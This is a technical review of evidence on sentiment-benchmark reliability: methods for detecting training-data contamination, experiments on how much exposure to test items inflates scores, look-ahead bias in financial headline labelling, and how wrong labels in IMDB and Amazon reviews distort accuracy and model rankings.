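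Li and Flanigan make their strongest argument by comparing two successive OpenAI models, davinci-001 and davinci-002. Average results rose on older datasets and fell on newer ones, which suggests that the update helped only with familiar tests. The zero-shot sentiment results fit this pattern. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 85.1% on the older SST-2, but fell from 50.4% and 48.8% to 34.8% on the two versions of the newer NewsMTSC. The pattern reverses when the prompt includes examples. SST-2 accuracy hardly changed, from 92.7% to 92.2%, while the NewsMTSC scores rose from 52.9% to 66.8% and from 43.2% to 61.0%. The sentiment evidence from this update therefore depends on whether the prompt includes examples.

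Li and Flanigan describe their method as good at catching possible contamination but poor at ruling out other causes. A cleaner version would need new texts of the same kind as the old ones, labelled by the same rules.

### Whether other items help or hurt prediction

A newer approach tests how a model's predictions change when it is shown other items from the same dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called CoDeC. A few reviews from an unfamiliar dataset should make the next review easier to predict, because they show the model what the texts are like. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra reviews add little information and may disrupt its recall.

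The tester first measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) of one item. The tester then puts another randomly chosen item before that item and measures the same tokens again. If the average falls, the item counts towards contamination, and the CoDeC score is the share of items that do. If 870 of 1,000 reviews become harder to predict, the score is 87%.

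Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and those between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. They tested the method on models with published training data, using datasets that were in that data and others that appeared later. The method achieved an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen dataset from the training data would score higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

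CoDeC scores are hard to interpret for sentiment tests. Amazon reviews from a 2023 collection were among the highest-scoring unseen datasets, at up to about 60%. Zawalski and colleagues explain that product reviews are common on the web, so a model can learn their style without training on those reviews. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it also scored as highly contaminated on MMLU questions it had not trained on. A model tuned on IMDB's training split would presumably score as contaminated on the test split for the same reason. CoDeC also works best on text without labels, because adding labels changes the score, so it gives little information about whether a model has learned the reference labels.

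CoDeC needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs only the model's output. They give the model a text up to a certain point and ask for the next token, once with three similar texts from the dataset in front and once without. They record whether the extra texts make a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong.

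Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions. To save money, Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per text, chosen from wording that the text shares with the extra texts. The score is the share of changes that are for the worse. In one patent that a model had trained on, the extra texts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from after its training, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

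On 11 open models with known training data, the method had a mean dataset-level AUC of 0.952, close to the 0.961 that Lau and colleagues measured for CoDeC on the same models. Earlier methods that use only a model's output scored between 0.56 and 0.73.

The results on commercial services were exploratory and mostly inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 did continue the text, but datasets they had probably trained on scored much like material from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the method to become less sensitive as models improve. If a model already predicts nearly every word of a common text correctly, the extra texts can change few of its predictions.

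### How often the detectors disagree

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five detectors on the same models and datasets, including IMDB. One was Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test. Two were quizzes. In the first, the model had to pick the original text from among three versions with synonyms swapped in. In the second, it had to pick which of four items came next in the dataset. The last two detectors used word probabilities. One examined the least likely words in each text, and the other tested whether the model gave the dataset a higher probability in its published order than when shuffled.

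If all five measured exposure, their results should rise and fall together. The strongest rank correlation between any two was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and most were between -0.1 and 0.1.

A tester could report the IMDB test split as contaminated or clean for Llama 3, depending on the detector used. The model answered 86% of the order quiz correctly, where guessing would give 25%, but only 41% of the wording quiz. In the completion test, naming the dataset raised the overlap significantly (p = 0.01), yet none of the ten completions was an exact or near match. The test comparing published with shuffled order found no significant difference (p = 0.21).

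The high score on the order quiz may come from clues in the reviews rather than from having seen the dataset. If neighbouring reviews in the file discuss the same film, a model can pick the next one by matching the film. Samuel and colleagues guarded against such clues in two other datasets by drawing all the options from one category.

Even the same detection method can give different results. Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-4 on ten IMDB training reviews and found an exact match. Samuel and colleagues used the same method and the same version of GPT-4, also with ten reviews, and found no exact or near match.

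Samuel and colleagues also tested the detectors on models whose exposure to the benchmarks was known. They replaced the original answers in six benchmarks with worked reasoning, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on varying shares of a split, from none of the items to all of them. None of the five detectors tracked how much of each benchmark the model had trained on. On a set of mathematics problems, the wording-quiz score fell from 60% to 37% after the model had trained on a quarter of them.

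Fu and colleagues offer one reason for such failures. They tested several detectors that classify single texts, comparing texts from a model's general training data with held-out texts from the same source. The detectors did little better than guessing. When the two groups came from different sources, the results varied widely depending on which source was easier to predict, so the detectors were responding to the kind of text rather than to whether the model had trained on it. CoDeC and the method of Lau and colleagues assess whole datasets and compare each text with itself, which should reduce this problem. But the unseen datasets used to test them are also newer than the training data and often of a different kind, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this may contribute to the separation between seen and unseen datasets.

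Finding no sign of contamination is weak evidence that a model has not seen a test set. A search misses items that were reformatted or paraphrased. A completion test misses items that influenced the model but that it cannot recite, and studies reviewed by Fu and colleagues found that word-for-word recall usually takes repeated exposure. The model may also refuse to recite. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method, asking the model for the first items of a dataset, GPT-4 gave no usable answer for any of the 14 splits, probably because its safety filters blocked copyrighted text.

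## Does having seen a test set raise the score?

Training on test items usually raises a model's score on them, but the gain can range from zero to tens of points. It depends on how often the items appeared in the training data, how much other text the model trained on afterwards, and how many of the items it would otherwise have got wrong. A model that already labels 95% of new reviews correctly can gain at most five points.

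The detection methods in the previous section can't measure this gain, because nobody has a copy of GPT-4 trained without IMDB. Researchers therefore train other models with and without test items in the training data and compare their scores.

### Labelled sentences in BERT's training data

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT models on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences from SST-5, each followed by its label. They kept another 1,000 test sentences out of the mixture. They then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 training sentences, as a developer building a sentiment classifier would. Both groups of test sentences were random samples from the same source, so a clear difference between the scores on them must come from the models having seen one group before.

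They measured this difference before and after fine-tuning. The difference before fine-tuning is called memorization. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so to measure memorization they hid the label after each test sentence and checked whether the model ranked the correct label above the others. The difference after fine-tuning, when the model performs the classification task, is called exploitation. If a fine-tuned model labels 42% of the seen sentences correctly and 35% of the unseen ones, exploitation is 7 points.

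With 200 copies of the SST-5 sentences in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorization was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. A model can therefore retain a label without using it in the task. When memorization was 10 points or lower, there was no exploitation.

Magar and Schwartz also tried SST-2 and a logical inference dataset, again with 100 copies. The smaller BERT model gained 2 to 6 points when there was little other text, and the gain shrank as they added more. The larger model gained nothing until the other text reached 300 million tokens, after which its gain grew to between 2 and 4 points. So adding other text doesn't always reduce the effect, at least at this small scale.

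Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to current models. BERT's training hides only 15% of the words, so a label that appears in 100 copies is hidden about 15 times. GPT-type models predict every word in turn and so learn from the label in every copy, which could make each copy affect the score more. On the other hand, these BERT models labelled only 70% to 77% of the unseen SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 87% to 89% for the standard BERT models after the same fine-tuning. That left far more mistakes for memorized labels to correct than there would be in a model that scores 95%.

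Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and, without fine-tuning it, tested it on the 67,349 sentences of the SST-2 training split. The model scored 48.3% when its training data contained none of the sentences, 54.9% when it contained the texts alone, and 51.0% when it contained the texts with a prompt and the labels. The researchers suggest that the added prompts and labels may have acted as noise. But 55.8% of the sentences are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. Because the model could hardly do the task, we can learn little from its results about how exposure affects a model that can.

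### How a model forgets test items

Language models train on so much text that a test item seen early may be followed by trillions of other words. Researchers often compare the amount of training to the Chinchilla rule, which comes from a 2022 study of how to use a fixed computing budget. The rule calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers now usually go well beyond this, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to use. The open model OLMo-7B trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times.

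Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on text that included questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Some questions appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. When trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for its size, the largest model correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. The advantage shrank with more training text. For a model with 124 million parameters, including questions 12 times raised the score on them by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount.

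To check whether forgetting was the reason, the researchers put all the copies in one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of further training data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. This required new clean text, since some of the effect persisted when they repeated the same 100 million tokens. They also interrupted the training of OLMo-7B to insert four copies of each question from four tests. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. On two of the tests, a gain of about 2 points remained.

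Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds a new adjustment. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.99997, so only 1% of an adjustment is left after about 150,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that their models forgot even faster than this calculation predicts. They infer from the calculation that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B what it saw in the first 10%. The calculation does not show that Llama has forgotten what it saw in the other 90%.

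Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. When they spread the copies evenly through training, four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19. They planted another group of questions early and then, as in the original, trained the model on another five times the Chinchilla amount. This time the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at the end. The effect of four copies was also significant, but the effects of the intermediate numbers were not, which they attribute to differences between the groups of questions. Such differences could also explain some of the effect of 144 copies, but it still isn't safe to assume that heavy repetition wears off completely.

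The timing of exposure matters too, but the experimental results conflict on how. Bordt and colleagues found that questions seen mostly near the beginning of training had the least effect, and questions spread evenly through training had the most. Magar and Schwartz found up to 17 points of exploitation from early exposure and none from late. Their learning rate fell steadily during training, so late sentences changed the model very little. When they held the rate constant, late exposure had more effect. Their training runs were also so short that the models had little time to forget anything.

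For sentiment tests, the end of training is the most worrying stage, because developers often add sentiment datasets during instruction tuning and the model is trained on little new text afterwards that could make it forget them. Neither of the two forgetting studies covers instruction tuning or uses a sentiment test.

### An adjusted accuracy below chance

Xu and colleagues did use a sentiment test, SST-2, with nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They multiply a model's accuracy by one minus a contamination factor. To get the factor, they ask the model 20 questions at each of four levels of exposure, for example by giving it half of a test item and asking for the rest. A person marks whether each answer shows exposure, and a set of rules combines the share of such answers at each level into the factor. A high share counts as "severe" for test items or their labels, and as "significant"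 for related texts or facts about the dataset.

None of these steps estimates how many test items the model got right because it had seen them. The factor is a rating of risk, and there is no reason to expect that multiplying an accuracy by it will give a meaningful accuracy. On SST-2, for example, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B model has an accuracy of 92.86% and a factor of 0.50, so its adjusted accuracy is 46.43%, which is below chance. The adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter version is even lower, at 30.40%. If a model really scored 30% on a two-label test like this, reversing its answers would raise its accuracy to 70%.

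Suppose the factor did measure m, the share of test items whose labels the model had memorised. If the model gets all of those right and has accuracy a on the rest, its total accuracy is m + (1 − m)a. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.9286 = 0.50 + 0.50a, so a is 0.857, and the model would still correctly label about 86% of the half it had not memorised. The same calculation for the 72-billion-parameter model gives 87%.

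Xu and colleagues don't always follow their own warning about how to read the adjusted figure. They take Qwen2.5-7B's adjusted score of 30.7% to mean that "its performance on truly novel examples is very low". They also report that the adjustment brings scores to within 4 points, on average, of the uncontaminated baseline, but for the Qwen models that baseline is itself an adjusted score. The comparison shows that the adjusted scores are similar before and after planting, but it doesn't show whether either is close to the model's accuracy on new sentences.

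### Memorised labels or a learned task

The unadjusted scores from the same experiment are more useful. Xu and colleagues trained each model further on text that included SST-2 items and then tested it on SST-2 again.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy, nothing planted (%) | Contamination factor | Adjusted accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the training set planted (%) | Accuracy with the test set planted (%) |
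|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-500M | 28.7 | 0 | 28.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| InstructLM-1.3B | 29.2 | 0 | 29.2 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73.2 | 0.42 | 42.6 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9 | 0.50 | 46.4 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 | 0.50 | 44.8 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6 | 0.68 | 30.7 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3 | 0.69 | 29.9 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.9 | 0.70 | 29.1 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
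| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8 | 0.68 | 30.4 | 96.2 | 98.3 |

The paper's main text describes the planted items in the second-to-last column as test sentences without labels, but its appendix describes them as training-set sentences, each followed by "is" and its label. The paper's discussion of a mathematics test agrees with the appendix, so the table uses the appendix's description.

The two InstructLM models are the paper's uncontaminated examples, because their developers trained them on filtered web text and they showed no sign of having seen SST-2. They scored about 29%, while a model that understood nothing and guessed would score about 50%. A gap of 21 points on 1,821 test sentences is too large to be explained by chance alone. Most likely, many of the answers contained no usable label. Xu and colleagues searched each response for a label and averaged three attempts, but they don't state how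 they scored a response without one. If they counted it as wrong, a model that guessed and gave a usable label 58% of the time would score 29%.

The effect of milder exposure fits this explanation. Planting research papers and encyclopedia text about sentiment analysis raised the InstructLM scores to between 38% and 39%. Planting papers that cite SST-2 raised them to between 41% and 42%. A model can learn few test labels from such papers, but they do use "positive" and "negative" as answers.

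Learning to answer in the right form would take a guessing model from 29% to 50%. To reach 92% or 95%, the model must also either remember the test or tell positive sentences from negative ones. The second seems more likely, because the InstructLM models in the table scored at most half a point lower after training on the training set than after training on the test set. If the main text is right that the planted items had no labels, memorised labels are even less likely to be the cause.

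A jump of this size can happen without changing the model's parameters. The original GPT-3 made a similar jump on SST-2 when the prompt included a few examples, which could not have taught it the labels of the test sentences. InstructLM, too, may have been able to recognise sentiment before the planting but not to express it as one of two words. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by restricting the answers to the two labels or adding a few examples to the prompt.

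A better design would also have separated memory from skill. Magar and Schwartz did so by keeping half of their test sentences unseen. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) instead trains some models on the test items and others on an equal number of different items from the same task. In its SST-2 experiment, the training set has 67,300 items and the test set has 1,821, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the model saw the test.

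With that reservation, the last two columns give the best available estimate of how much seeing the test itself raises capable models' scores. For the four Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or more, planting the test set gave scores 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than planting the training set. The difference was zero for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 8.3 points for the smallest Qwen model, which started at 73.2%.

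On LIAR2, where models sort political statements into six degrees of truth, the same comparison gives a difference of 13.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16.8 for the 72-billion-parameter one. After training on the LIAR2 training set, those models got about two thirds of the items wrong, so memorizing the answers could raise their scores far more than on SST-2.

### When the model knows what the share price did next

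Financial sentiment analysis has a further problem that can arise even if no benchmark was in the training data. Investors test a sentiment model by having it label old headlines and checking whether the shares then moved in the predicted direction. If the model was trained on later news, its labels may reflect what happened to the shares. Economists call this look-ahead bias.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, illustrate look-ahead bias with a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its quarterly results tomorrow. A model may label the headline bad news if its training data included the results and they were poor. Glasserman and Lin distinguish this from a distraction effect, in which general information about a company affects how the model classifies a headline. For example, a model may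 label the same headline good news if its training data showed that Google had a good year.

To measure the two effects together, they had GPT-3.5 label each headline twice, once as published and once with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They then simulated buying shares in companies with good news and betting against those with bad news, holding each position for about a day. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so they could compare headlines from before and after that date. The table gives the average daily return in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

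| Headlines | Period | Company named | Name removed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, companies of all sizes | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web, companies of all sizes | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
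| Thomson Reuters, large companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

The named headlines were less profitable in the earlier period, although look-ahead bias should have made them more profitable. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. One of their examples is the news in 2015 that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan when the headline included the name and good when it did not. The shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model's answer may have reflected the collapse, which came too late to affect a one-day trade.

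The experiment measures only the sum of the two effects, so a larger distraction effect could be masking a substantial look-ahead bias. Removing names also leaves clues. One altered headline still mentions the game "Halo Infinite", which identifies Microsoft. The result also depends on the measure. For the web headlines in the earlier period, removing names raised simulated returns, but the share of headlines on which the model picked the wrong direction rose from 17.6% to 39.0%.

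Later models can recall market history. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about share prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on exact prices to 93% on how shares reacted to particular events. They also tested five trading programs built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the middle of 2021, although the market rose by about 13% in both periods. This drop doesn't measure bias in sentiment labels, because the programs use prices and other data as well as news, and the two periods can differ in many ways besides whether the training data covered them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test for the bias and applies it to headlines that Llama 3.3 labelled as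 good, bad or neutral.

Look-ahead bias can inflate the results of a trading test but lower the score on a benchmark with human labels. In the Financial PhraseBank, for example, the reference labels don't depend on the later share price. A model that has memorized that a company's shares rose after a fall in profit might label the sentence reporting that fall as positive and lose a point.

### The likely effect on a test with two labels

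These experiments used models with very different starting scores, so their gains in points aren't comparable. The share of mistakes that exposure removed is more informative. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model answered 55% of unseen questions correctly, so it got 45% wrong. Exposure to 144 copies raised its score by 19 points, removing about 42% of those mistakes, while four copies raised it by 1 point, removing about 2%. For a model that labels 95% of new reviews correctly, the same shares would mean gains of 2.1 points and 0.1 points.

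| Exposure | Share of mistakes removed | Equivalent gain for a model at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies, spread through training | 2% | 0.1 points |
| 144 copies, spread through training | 42% | 2.1 points |
| SST-2 test set in place of its training set at the end of training, Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters | 30% to 56% | 1.5 to 2.8 points |

The last row comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment. It probably overstates the effect of a few stray copies of the test set on the web, because the models were trained on the planted text three times and then tested without further training. It may also understate the total effect of exposure, because the Qwen models could already have seen SST-2.

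A strong model could therefore plausibly gain zero to 3 points on SST-2 or IMDB from having seen the test set, though a gain near 3 would require heavy or late exposure to the labels. That is too little to raise a poor classifier's score to 95%, but enough to change the order of two models as close as ChatGPT and the fine-tuned T5 were on SST-2 in 2023.

The InstructLM results show that labelled examples of the task can raise the scores of weak models far more, but much of that gain comes from a real ability that carries over to new reviews.

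Having seen a test set can raise a score more when the test has more labels, because models tend to make more mistakes on such tests. If seeing the test set beforehand removed 42% of the mistakes ChatGPT made on five-label film reviews in 2023, its score would rise by 22 points.

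## How many test labels are wrong, and what that does to a score

Probably between 1% and 4% of the labels in the IMDB test set are wrong. The estimate depends on which reviews the auditors checked and whether they counted reviews that readers disagreed about. That error rate hardly affects a choice between a good model and a poor one, but it is larger than many of the score differences between leading models.

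### How a star rating becomes a wrong label

An IMDB or Amazon label is wrong when the reviewer's rating does not match the text. One IMDB reviewer complains of clichés, says the last ten minutes "ruined all the rest", and concludes that "the form was good, but the content pretty horrible." The reference label is positive, so the reviewer gave the film at least seven out of ten. Crowd workers judged the review negative. Chong, Hong and Manning, who found it while searching for label errors, also found a review labelled negative that ends "Definitely would recommend."

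One cause of wrong labels is that users rewrite a review without changing its star rating. *Fault in your stars* (2017) reports this about app users, based on a survey. It also reports that in a hand check of 8,600 app reviews, about 20% had a rating that did not match the text.

Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, found mismatches between text and star rating in a similar share, 18.6%, of 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. Most were mild, such as a positive text with three stars. Only about 11% of the mismatches, or 2% of all the reviews, paired a positive text with one or two stars or a negative text with four or five. The 2% figure is the better comparison for IMDB, which leaves out middling ratings, but it is uncertain because a classifier judged the sentiment of the texts and got 17% of a hand-labelled sample wrong.

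### Two checks of the same film reviews

Re-reading all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take a lot of work, so Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which ones to check. They trained a simple classifier and used it to estimate the probability of each label for reviews it had not trained on. The algorithm used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many reviews (1,310), starting with those whose labels looked least likely.

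Five crowd workers judged each flagged review, and 725 labels, or 2.9% of the test set, got fewer than three votes. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 of those reviews, and no answer got a majority for the other 552.

The Amazon dataset has almost 10 million reviews, of which the algorithm flagged 533,249. Workers checked a random 1,000 of these and rejected 732 labels. Applying that share to all the flagged reviews gives an error rate of 3.9% for the whole dataset.

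When Chong, Hong and Manning tried the same procedure, they found that some workers answered implausibly fast and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. They had the flagged reviews checked again with four added controls. Workers had to pass a test of four easy questions, and the researchers included more questions with known answers during the work. They accepted only experienced workers in six English-speaking countries and set a target pay of $10 an hour.

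| Check of IMDB test labels | Reviews checked | Labels rejected | Share of the test set | Rejected with an agreed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% | 173 |
| Chong, Hong and Manning, same reviews | 1,310 | 541 | 2.2% | 183 |
| Chong, Hong and Manning, reviews flagged by a better detector | 1,310 | 909 | 3.6% | 328 |

The second group of workers accepted 249 of the 725 labels that the first group had rejected, and rejected 65 of the 585 that the first group had accepted, so the verdict changed for 24% of the reviews. Agreement among workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.131, not far above chance, to 0.464. On the Amazon sample, it rose from 0.014 to 0.556, while the number of rejected labels fell from 732 to 510. That lowers the estimated error rate for Amazon from 3.9% to about 2.7%.

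Audits like this also contain labelling errors, even in the stricter version. Experts labelled 100 of the flagged reviews, half from each dataset, without seeing the earlier answers. The first group of workers agreed with the experts on 52 reviews and the second group on 72. In 17 of the 28 reviews where the second group and the experts disagreed, the second group had accepted a label that the experts did not, so the figure of 541 may be too low.

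### Errors in reviews that nobody checked

Both checks covered only the reviews that one algorithm had flagged. Chong, Hong and Manning then tried a better detector, made of three fine-tuned encoders. They averaged the encoders' probabilities, ranked the reviews by how unlikely their labels were, and had workers check the top 1,310. The workers rejected 909 labels, so the first algorithm must have missed several hundred errors.

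Northcutt and colleagues measured how many wrong labels their algorithm had missed in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Experts examined a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged and rejected 16% of the labels, mostly because the image also showed something else on the list of labels. Including these missed errors raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues had first confirmed.

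Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues (2024), in *LlamBERT*, provide another estimate for IMDB. They fine-tuned an encoder that matched 96.68% of the test labels, which left 830 mismatches. They drew 100 of these at random and had people label them independently. The people agreed with the model on 39 reviews and with the reference label on 32, and judged the other 29 mixed or neutral. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 830 labels are plainly wrong, or 1.3% of the test set. That is close to the 328 agreed corrections that Chong, Hong and Manning found using a different method. This estimate from *LlamBERT* leaves out any review on which the model and the label are both wrong.

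A random sample would avoid this problem because it includes errors that no detector would find. Estimating an error rate near 4% to within one percentage point would take about 1,500 randomly chosen reviews, only slightly more than each team had workers read.

Lin, Krever and colleagues reduce the work further in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026). They check more records from the groups where errors seem likely, then weight the results to remove the bias this causes. On 33,403 wildlife records, they needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within two points. An earlier method that also let the auditor stop at any time needed 4,021.

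They argue that the direction of errors matters as well as their number. Mistaking cattle for lions inflates a biodiversity score much more than confusing two common species. Similarly, if polite reviewers gave high ratings to films they disliked, a test that used those ratings as labels would make a good model seem too negative.

### Labels based on the author's other posts

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, found a much higher error rate when annotators read more posts by each user. They took 120 tweets from a 2016 SemEval test of sentiment toward a topic. For each tweet they collected two more posts by the same user, about the same topic where possible and usually from within two years. Three of the researchers judged the user's attitude from all three posts and rejected 28 of the original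 labels, or 23.3%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 31%. It also wasn't random, since the researchers picked two tweets for each of 60 topics from those still online.

Many of these labels may have been correct for the original annotators' task, which was to judge the attitude in a single tweet. Xiao and colleagues instead judged the attitude of the person who wrote it, which they assume is stable over the period. Their example is a devoted fan of the football club Arsenal. If that fan writes an angry tweet after a defeat, the tweet is negative about Arsenal even though the fan's attitude to the club is positive.

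Their rules also make some label changes likely. One clear post can decide the label when the other two are unclear, so a tweet's new label can depend on text that the original test doesn't give the model. The annotators could also choose neutral, which the original test had excluded, so every tweet they judged neutral counts as a label error.

The three annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71), so the new task seems workable. But its error rate is better read as evidence that a single tweet often doesn't show what its author thinks. It isn't comparable with the 2.9% for IMDB, where the workers judged the same text that a model would receive.

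### What random errors do to a score

Suppose that a test has two labels, that a share r of its reference labels is wrong, and that these errors are random, meaning unrelated to the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy a matches the reference label when both are right, which happens on a share a(1 − r) of the texts. It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two labels there is only one wrong answer. That adds (1 − a)r, so

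observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r).

If a share r = 2.9% of the labels in a two-label test are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores 95.2%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 92.4%. The difference between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.8, but their order stays the same, as it would for any r below 50%. With k labels, if the wrong labels and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes, differences in accuracy are multiplied by 1 − rk/(k − 1).

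Chong, Hong and Manning ran an experiment that gives a rough check of the formula. They deliberately corrupted 5% of the IMDB labels. A model that matched 94.2% of the original test labels matched 90.1% of the test labels after the corruption, and the formula predicts 89.8%.

The ranking of models is less reliable when one class has more label errors than the other. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes such errors with a table of the probability that a text of each true class receives each label. Suppose that half of 1,000 reviews are negative, and 30 of the negative ones are labelled positive. One model classifies every negative review correctly and 90% of the positive ones, so its true accuracy is 95%. Another classifies every positive review correctly and 89% of the negative ones, so its true accuracy is 94.5%. Measured against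 the faulty labels, the first scores 92.0% and the second 92.2%. The ranking reverses even though neither model has learned anything about the errors, because mislabelled negative reviews lower the score more for the model that is better at recognising negative reviews.

The formula also works in reverse, to estimate true accuracy from a score, but the estimate depends heavily on which label errors are counted. GPT-4 scored 96.40% on the full IMDB test set in Csanády and colleagues' zero-shot test. If 1.3% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 97.6%; if 2.9% are wrong, it is 99.3%. If 3.6% are wrong, a perfect model would score only 96.4%, yet Csanády and colleagues' encoder scored 96.68%.

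The 3.6% therefore can't all be random errors. Most of those labels belong to reviews on which the workers didn't agree, and when a review has no clear sentiment, its label isn't the opposite of the right answer. The encoder had also trained on 25,000 labels produced by the same rating rule, so it could have learned some of that rule's errors.

### When a model has learned the errors

A model can learn the pattern in systematic label errors, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. When Csanády and colleagues flipped a random part of the IMDB training labels, their encoder's accuracy barely fell. Training it on labels written by Llama 2, which differed from the originals on 4.61% of the reviews, reduced its accuracy more than flipping a similar share at random.

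If the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, a model gains points by repeating them. Suppose 29 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. A model with 98% true accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, scores 95.2%, as before. A second model classifies only 950 texts correctly, but on all 29 mislabelled texts it gives the same wrong label as the test set. It scores 97.9%, almost three points higher than the more accurate model.

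Chong, Hong and Manning observed this kind of inflation in a different task, labelling the words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. About 20% of the crowd workers' majority labels differed from the experts' labels. Models trained on the crowd labels matched 89.3% of the crowd's test labels but only 82.0% of the experts'. Random errors in the test labels would have made the measured score lower than the true one.

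The best-known evidence on how label errors affect rankings comes from image classification. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that their order reversed on the images whose labels had been corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. These images made up only 2.9% of the corrected test set, too few to change the overall order. If they had made up 9%, ResNet-18 would have ranked above the larger ResNet-50.

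Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn systematic label errors more readily. Their selection of images probably also explains some of the reversal. They used ResNet-50 to find the errors, so the corrected images are ones where ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label and people agreed with the prediction. Models of the same family should do well on these images, and ResNet-50 came second.

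Correcting labels can also raise scores more for one type of model than for another. With Volkov and colleagues' new ImageNet labels, models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while language models that accept images gained 5% to 6%. If the same holds for sentiment, tests with uncorrected labels underrate zero-shot language models relative to encoders fine-tuned on those labels.

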